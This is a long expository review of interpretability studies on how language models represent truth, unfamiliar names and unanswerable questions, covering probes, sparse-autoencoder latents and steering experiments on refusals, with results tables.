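| Invented, spelled like fictional names | 0.9% | 3.1% | 5.7% | 44% | 23% | 32% |
| Fictional | 2.2% | 1.9% | 5.1% | 40% | 37% | 45% |
| Random vectors | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.8% | 14% | 14% | 21% |

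An earlier version of the study, *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, reported that invented names moved the boundary more than fiction did. In the newer figures for lost truths, this is clear only for medicines. There is little difference for words, and fiction had the larger effect for cities, perhaps because many fictional places have a real location. Random vectors caused about as many lost truths as invented names did, or more. The two styles of spelling gave similar results, so the losses probably don't depend on letter patterns. All the losses are small, which could be because the network keeps invented statements apart from true ones, or because the probe has enough dimensions to accept another group of statements without losing the first.

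The gains may be more informative about obscure facts. Labelling invented statements "true" led the probe to classify many real truths it had missed as true, far more than labelling random vectors did. If the models had not learned most of these truths, this would suggest that obscure facts lie near invented ones in the hidden states, as the third class requires. However, Dies and colleagues didn't check which of them the models knew. They also applied the retrained probes only to true statements, so the probes may also classify more false statements as true.

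Spelling also mattered more for the gains. The two invented groups for medicines had 1,000 statements each, but the group with names spelled like real medicines gained 52% of the missed truths, while the group with names spelled like fictional ones gained only 23%. So at least part of what invented and missed statements share may be how the names look.

How far the boundary moves also depends on the probe. After random vectors were relabelled, the mean-difference probe no longer accepted about 40% of the true statements it had previously accepted for cities, 54% for medicines and 79% for words. That probe relies on the average of the "true" class, which shifts when unrelated vectors are added to the class. Dies and colleagues attribute the instability to the probe rather than to the models.

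They also put 100 of the relabelled statements into a prompt as context and asked the models whether a true statement was correct. The median model stopped accepting just over half of the truths it had accepted before when the context used invented cities, compared with 27% when it used fictional cities. This shows that unfamiliar context changes a model's answers, but it can't confirm the probe results, because a new prompt changes the model's hidden states and retraining a probe does not.

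### Sensitivity to wording

A statement's wording can also be unfamiliar to a model that knows the fact. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) changed the form of statements without changing their meaning, such as by adding typos or rephrasing them. True and false statements became harder to separate in the models' hidden states as the text became less like their training data. This happened in four model families and with three probing methods.

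For a two-way probe, then, a known fact with a typo may look like an unknown one. In an example from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, a mean-difference probe correctly classified a statement as false at the full stop, with a score of 0.39, but gave 0.95, which means true, at a question mark later in the text. The three-way probes were unaffected by such additions in the paper's examples, because they respond mainly to the word that determines whether the statement is true.

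Known facts with misspelled names would be a useful test of the third class. If a model still answers correctly that "Rigga" is in "Latvja" but the probe returns "neither", the probe is reacting to the spelling.

### Is a readable pattern a belief?

Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) raise a more general objection in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Probes that did well on the statements they were trained on often failed on simple variations, such as negated statements. Even a probe that passed every such test might detect something that only correlates with truth, such as whether a statement is widely repeated. Hidden states contain much information about a text, including its length and language, and not all of it counts as belief.

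They don't conclude that models have no beliefs. In a later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, they propose four requirements for calling a pattern a belief: it should be accurate, coherent across related statements, and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output. For truth, the three-way probe partly meets the accuracy and uniformity requirements, and the interventions provide some evidence of use. For "neither", there is good evidence of accuracy on invented names, but no evidence that the model uses the pattern.

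In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) nevertheless treat the three outputs as belief, disbelief and suspended belief. They examine how well a belief holds up alongside other statements that the model doesn't reject. If a model gives "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" the same support but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, its belief about Oslo is more fragile than its belief about Paris.

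To measure the stability of a belief $P$, they take each statement $x$ that the probe classifies as true or neither and give the model the text "Given $x$, $P$". A second probe estimates how strongly the hidden state supports this conditional. The stability of $P$ is the share of these statements for which that estimate stays above a threshold. If it does so for 176 out of 200 statements, the stability is 0.88, which was also the typical average for beliefs about cities.

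These scores are somewhat related to behaviour. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs moved more under a user's repeated challenges than stable beliefs that had similar support on their own. The probabilities were also nearly coherent, typically needing adjustments of 0.015 to 0.062 to become fully coherent. But the second probe learned from labels that follow a logical rule for conditionals, so some of this coherence may come from its training.

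The results make it more plausible that "true" tracks something belief-like. They are weaker evidence about "neither", because the study tests how beliefs respond to other statements, not whether the model suspends judgement on obscure facts. A person who suspends judgement about whether Oasis first played at the Boardwalk has understood the claim and found no reason to accept or reject it. A probe trained on names like Staakess and Marbate could label the claim "neither" because the words are unfamiliar to the network.

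## Does the network use an internal signal of unfamiliarity when it answers?

In at least some models, strengthening an internal signal for unfamiliar names makes the model decline questions far more often, and removing it makes the model decline far less often. It is much less clear whether the signal affects which answer the model gives when it must choose "yes" or "no".

### Readable signals and signals that matter

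A pattern that a probe can read may have no influence on the answer. Suppose the last hidden state contains two numbers, one for the evidence about a claim and one for how familiar its names are, and the yes/no score equals the first number. The hidden states (1, 5) and (1, −5) then both give a score of 1, even though a probe could read the difference in familiarity perfectly.

To test for influence, researchers steer the model, which means adding a multiple of some direction $d$ to the hidden state $h$:

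$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

Steering adds $\alpha d$ to $h$, so if the score is $w \cdot h$, it changes by $\alpha\,(w \cdot d)$. With $w = (1, 0)$ and $d = (0, 1)$, the change is zero for any $\alpha$. With the same $d$, $w = (1, 0.4)$ and $\alpha = 5$, the score rises by 2. This formula only works at the last layer. A change in an earlier layer can affect other components in complicated ways, so researchers let the network finish its computation and compare the outputs.

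Adding a direction shows that the network can respond to it, while removing it tests whether the network normally relies on it. Removal is often better evidence because a large addition can produce hidden states that never occur with real text, and the model may behave oddly for reasons unrelated to what the direction represents.

### Finding a signal for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such directions in Gemma 2, mainly the version with 2 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild a hidden state from a few items in a long list of directions:

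$$h \approx c + \sum_j a_j(h)\, d_j$$

Here $c$ is a constant vector, and $a_j(h)$ measures how strongly direction $d_j$ is present. Training penalises the number of non-zero activations, so only a few directions are active for any one token. A direction together with its activation is called a latent, and many latents respond to one recognisable thing.

The search had five steps:

1. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, and had the model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by".
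2. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest.
3. They recorded which latents were active at the last token of each name.
4. For each latent, they subtracted the share of known names that activated it from the share of unknown names that did. A latent active on 90% of unknown names and 10% of known ones would score 0.8. They also did the reverse, to find latents for known names.
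5. They kept the latent whose worst score across the four types of name was highest, so that it had to work for all of them.

The best latents were in the middle layers, from about layer 9. One was active on names like LeBron James, and another on names like Wilson Brown, a made-up player. The latent for unknown names also responded to "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". These titles contain only ordinary English words, so odd spelling can't be the whole explanation, though it might be for the three-way truth probe's results on invented cities. Ferrando and colleagues also tested 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended. The latents for unknown names were active more often on these titles, and the latents for known names less often. Some of the titles may still have appeared in the training data.

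These latents concern names, not individual facts, so they wouldn't show whether a model can recall where Oasis played its first gig.

### Steering the signal

Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase about lacking information or access to it, so refusals on safety grounds did not count. As a control, they added random latents at the same strength.

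Without steering, the model declined to answer some questions. Adding the signal for unknown names raised the refusal rate to almost 100% for all four types of name. It could also make the model decline to say where LeBron James was born. Adding the signal for known names lowered the refusal rate only slightly, but in one example it made the model supply an occupation and a birth date for Wilson Brown.

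These pushes were about twice as large as the hidden state itself, so removing the signal is an important test of whether the model ordinarily uses it. To remove the signal for unknown names, the researchers changed every weight matrix that writes to the hidden state so that none could write along this direction. Refusals then fell sharply, so the 2-billion-parameter model does seem to rely on the signal. Results were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

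The autoencoders were trained on the base version of Gemma, which was not trained to decline questions. So the network had learned to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones before chat training, which probably connected this distinction to refusals.

The signal also affects recall. Some attention heads retrieve facts by attending to the name, and they attend to it less if the name is unknown. Adding the signal for unknown names reduced this attention even for well-known names, and adding the signal for known names increased it. A steered model may therefore decline to answer partly because it can no longer retrieve the fact.

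In one test, Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma yes/no questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?" Gemma leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Adding the signal for unknown names to questions about known ones lowered the score for "yes" relative to "no", and adding the signal for known names to questions about unknown ones raised it slightly.

This experiment comes closer than the others to testing a forced answer, but its result has two possible explanations. The steered model's answer may reflect reduced familiarity with the name, or the signal may push every answer towards "no". Asking "Is the player LeBron James unfamiliar to you?" would distinguish them. The signal should move the answer to that question towards "yes" under the first explanation and towards "no" under the second.

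### A standing response of "I can't answer"

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, seems to arrive at refusals in a different order, starting with a tendency to decline that familiar names switch off. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologises and says it can't find a record of him, but when given only the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, it writes "Pickleball".

Researchers traced the difference through the network's features, which are similar to the latents above. Any question in the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features. A name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features. If the name is Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers become active and suppress both groups, so the model can reply "Basketball".

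Interventions mostly supported this account. When the model was asked about Batkin, activating the "known answer" features made it name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When it was asked about Jordan, suppressing those features sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". However, activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity. The features are probably only part of the mechanism.

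The mechanism can also fail when a model recognises a name but lacks the fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Some "known answer" features were weakly active, probably because the model recognised his name. Suppressing these features strongly enough made Claude decline to answer. This is a single case, but it suggests that the model estimates whether it should know an answer partly from how familiar the subject is. Such a signal would fail to flag many obscure facts that the model lacks about famous people and places.

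### Declining by default and answering "no" by default

Declining by default is different from answering "no" by default. In the three-answer model, $u$ measures the pull towards "unknown". Suppose $u$ starts at 4 and a familiar name lowers it to 0.5. The model then declines questions about unfamiliar people and answers questions about famous ones, unless it is almost undecided between "yes" and "no". The value of $u$ doesn't determine $b$, the lean between "yes" and "no". If a program accepts only those two words, $u$ has no effect and $b$ decides the answer on an unknown item.

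A network could therefore have a strong tendency to decline and still answer "yes" when it has to choose, as Gemma did with names it didn't recognise. The two defaults could also be connected. Refusals often contain negative words, so features that promote a refusal may also make "no" more likely. In an experiment by Song and colleagues, models switched to "Unanswerable" more readily from "no" than from "yes", which fits this explanation, but they didn't examine the network's features.

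### Predicting an error before the model answers

A signal that a name is unfamiliar can't identify every missing fact, so researchers have also looked for signs that the model is about to answer incorrectly. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the hidden state at the last token of a question, before the model began its answer. They averaged the hidden states separately for questions the model went on to answer correctly and those it got wrong, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction.

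They trained this probe on quiz questions from TriviaQA, then tested it on other subjects in six open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained a classifier on a numerical summary of the question's text and asked each model for its confidence. The table gives the AUC (0.5 is chance), averaged over the six models.

| Questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
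|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On TriviaQA, the text classifier did slightly better than the probe, so some questions are recognisably hard from their wording. The probe transferred better to new factual subjects, which suggests that the hidden state contains information about what this particular model can recall. The probe failed on word problems, where success depends on reasoning that the model has not yet done. Stated confidence usually predicted success poorly, but in Llama 3.3 70B it predicted success at simple arithmetic better than the probe did (0.91 against 0.84).

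Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for an answer. The questions that got this reply had lower probe scores than questions the models answered incorrectly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the probe's direction also measures confidence. This is plausible, but they counted "I don't know" as an incorrect answer when training the probe, so these replies helped determine the direction. They also ran no steering experiments.

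Even if the direction measures confidence, the model needn't have a separate signal for missing knowledge. The size of $k$, the evidence about the claim, would also predict whether the model will be right. The probe therefore fits hypothesis A as well as hypothesis C. If the model leaned strongly towards a wrong fact, the probe would wrongly predict a correct answer. For example, the probe indicated high confidence when Mistral 7B gave 1892 as the birth year of A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882.

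Ferrando and colleagues found a latent with a similar role in an older Gemma chat model. Its activity just before the reply separated correct answers from errors with an AUC of 0.73. The texts that activated it most contained phrases such as "for reasons unknown" and "not disclosed". These phrases describe things the public doesn't know, so the network may partly use a general concept of missing information to represent that it is about to make an error.

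### Signals for questions that have no answer

A question can also be unanswerable because the prompt lacks the necessary information. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, gave Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B a passage and a question, and told them to answer "unanswerable" if the passage didn't contain the answer. At several layers and positions, they computed a candidate direction by subtracting the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones. They chose the direction that, when added, most increased the probability of the word "unanswerable".

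At the highest strength, adding the direction made the models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. Subtracting it at the same strength lowered the rates to 19.4% and 2.0%. Lavi and colleagues selected the direction for its effect on abstention, which partly explains this success. But the direction also classified questions well without steering, with an average macro-F1 of about 84% in Llama and 82% in Gemma, compared with about 72% and 76% for the models' own replies to the same kind of prompt.

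A signal that detects when a passage lacks the information needed to answer a question may not detect when the model's weights lack a fact. Kamiński and colleagues tested whether probes trained on one kind of unanswerable question work on others in six open-weight models. Probes transferred well between two sets of maths problems with missing information (AUCs of 0.77–0.97) and between two sets of questions about passages (0.77–0.90). But a probe trained on questions nobody can answer performed near chance on one of the maths sets (0.46–0.57).

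This might mean that "nobody knows" has its own direction, but the researchers leave the question open. After they removed the part of the hidden states that word frequencies could predict, the AUC on that maths set rose above 0.65 in three of the six models. The apparent separation also changed with the layer and with how they measured the angle between directions.

It is also doubtful that a signal for unanswerable questions marks obscure facts. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) compared questions that a model answered correctly, answerable questions it got wrong, and questions with no definite answer. The table shows their average scores in Gemma 2 2B, in standard deviations.

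| Question | Confidence in the answer | Answerability score from the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, and the model was right | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, but the model was wrong | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| No definite answer | −0.05 | −0.90 |

The answerability score is almost the same for questions the model gets wrong as for questions it gets right. Confidence differs between these two groups, but it is nearly the same for wrong answers as for answers to impossible questions. The questions the model gets wrong probably involve many obscure facts and some that it learned incorrectly. If so, "I don't know" and "nobody knows" depend on different information in the network.

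The pattern held in all five models, but it comes from SelfAware, where the answerable questions are written like quiz questions. Wagner found that the wording alone separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUC of 0.87. The answerability score may therefore group right and wrong answers together because their questions look alike.

### False premises

Wagner reduced this problem with CREPE, a set of real questions from one Reddit forum and the same period. About a quarter of them assume something false. The table gives the range of AUCs across five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters for detecting a false assumption.

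| What predicts a false premise | AUC |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer, with or without a trained classifier | 0.49–0.58 |
| The model's assessment of its own answer | 0.54–0.58 |
| Asking whether the model can answer | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking whether the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| The words of the question | 0.59 |
| Hidden state, trained classifier | 0.69–0.73 |
| Hidden state, difference of averages | 0.74–0.78 |

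The models' confidence in their answers was almost useless for telling true premises from false ones, so they answered fluently either way. Asking them about the premise worked somewhat better, with AUCs of 0.64–0.67 in four models, but Qwen2.5-3B scored below chance. The hidden states separated true from false premises better than any kind of answer did, but their AUC was below 0.8, which still means many mistakes.

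Detecting a false premise is also different from detecting missing knowledge, because a model often needs to have learned the fact that the premise contradicts. These results are therefore better evidence of a general gap between hidden states and answers than of an unfamiliarity signal.

### Why an answer can ignore a readable signal

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) reported this gap in two much older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. It compared probes with direct answers on three sets of questions. The probes were always more accurate, but the difference varied widely. For GPT-J, it was 0.7 percentage points on BoolQ (yes/no questions), 4.5 on science questions and 20.6 on CREAK (true and false claims).

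Some earlier work described disagreements between a probe and the model's answer as lying. Liu and colleagues found that the two rarely contradicted each other with high confidence, except on CREAK. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration on uncertain items, meaning their probabilities more closely matched how often they were right.

The default answer could produce this kind of advantage. Suppose $k = 0.3$ and $b = -1.3$. The model answers "no" with a probability of about 0.73, although its evidence slightly favours "yes". A trained probe can learn an offset that cancels $b$, which would give "true" a probability of 0.57. The probe is right more often on such items even though it contains no more knowledge than the answer does.

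The probe also has the advantage of being trained on many labelled examples, while the model answers without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on such examples, it outperformed the probe by 6.9 points on the science questions and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe was still ahead by 1.7 points on BoolQ. So without this training, the model's answers may contain less information than its hidden state partly because the model hasn't learned to use that information for this task.

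However, a constant default can't explain the results on false premises, where some of the information in the hidden state doesn't reach the answer. AUC depends only on how the scores order the questions, and adding the same number to every score doesn't change that order. Qwen2.5-7B gave sound premises an average score of 0.93 and false ones 0.84, so it called nearly all of them sound. Lowering all its scores would make it reject more premises, but it would still rank them as poorly as before.

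Perhaps the later layers favour a fluent answer so strongly that a weak signal of unfamiliarity makes no difference. Or the probe may combine small clues that no part of the network combines. We can't tell which explanation is right from the network's answers alone or from a probe.

The form of the question also affects the answer. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that Minerva-7B could correct a falsehood when a prompt asked for the correct information, but accepted the same falsehood when a question presupposed it. A model may have the fact but fail to use it because the question is about something else.

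If that were the only problem, telling the model to check would solve it, and in some tests this does help a great deal. Kamiński and colleagues tried two ways of making four models abstain on unanswerable questions. One added a single line to the prompt, and the other used a probe, replacing the model's reply with a refusal when the probe's score was high enough. The average share of appropriate replies, including correct answers to answerable questions, rose from 37% to 62% with the prompt and to 56% with the probe. The probe did worse largely because a threshold learned on one kind of question was wrong for another.

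When Wagner told a model to check premises, it challenged sound ones about as often as false ones, with false challenges in 57% of cases. Giving the same instruction only when the probe detected a problem tripled the share of challenges that were justified. The model could follow the instruction but made poor use of the information about when to apply it.

### The missing experiment

None of these researchers steered an unfamiliarity signal and then measured the answers to a claim and its negation. That experiment would show whether the signal helps produce the default answer. The table uses the earlier scores for Riga to show what could happen when an experimenter adds the signal while the network processes a known fact.

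| Effect of the signal | $k$ | $b$ | "Riga is in Latvia" | "Riga is not in Latvia" | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or only makes "unknown" more likely | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 | −3.0 | yes, no |
| Weakens recall | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.8 | no, no |
| Pushes answers towards "no" | 2.5 | −3.0 | −0.5 | −5.5 | no, no |
| Makes the claim look false | −2.5 | −0.5 | −3.0 | 2.0 | no, yes |

Weaker recall and a push towards "no" give the same replies, so the experimenter has to record the scores to tell them apart. The effect on attention in Gemma makes weaker recall a serious possibility. If the signal does weaken recall, it would reveal the model's existing default, and a model with a positive $b$ would answer "yes" to both statements. Testing models that lean in opposite directions would therefore help to separate the two explanations.

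The experiment should also remove the signal on obscure facts. If the signal causes the model to default to "no", $b$ should move towards zero. If $b$ stays the same and the model still answers "no" to both statements, the default must have another cause.

A steered model may also stop processing "not" correctly, which would look like a change in the default. Reversed comparisons would guard against this because they don't need the word. The pushes should stay within the range the signal reaches on real text, and pushes of the same size in random directions should have little effect. Replacing "yes" and "no" with letters would show whether the signal shifts the model towards a particular word or a particular verdict.
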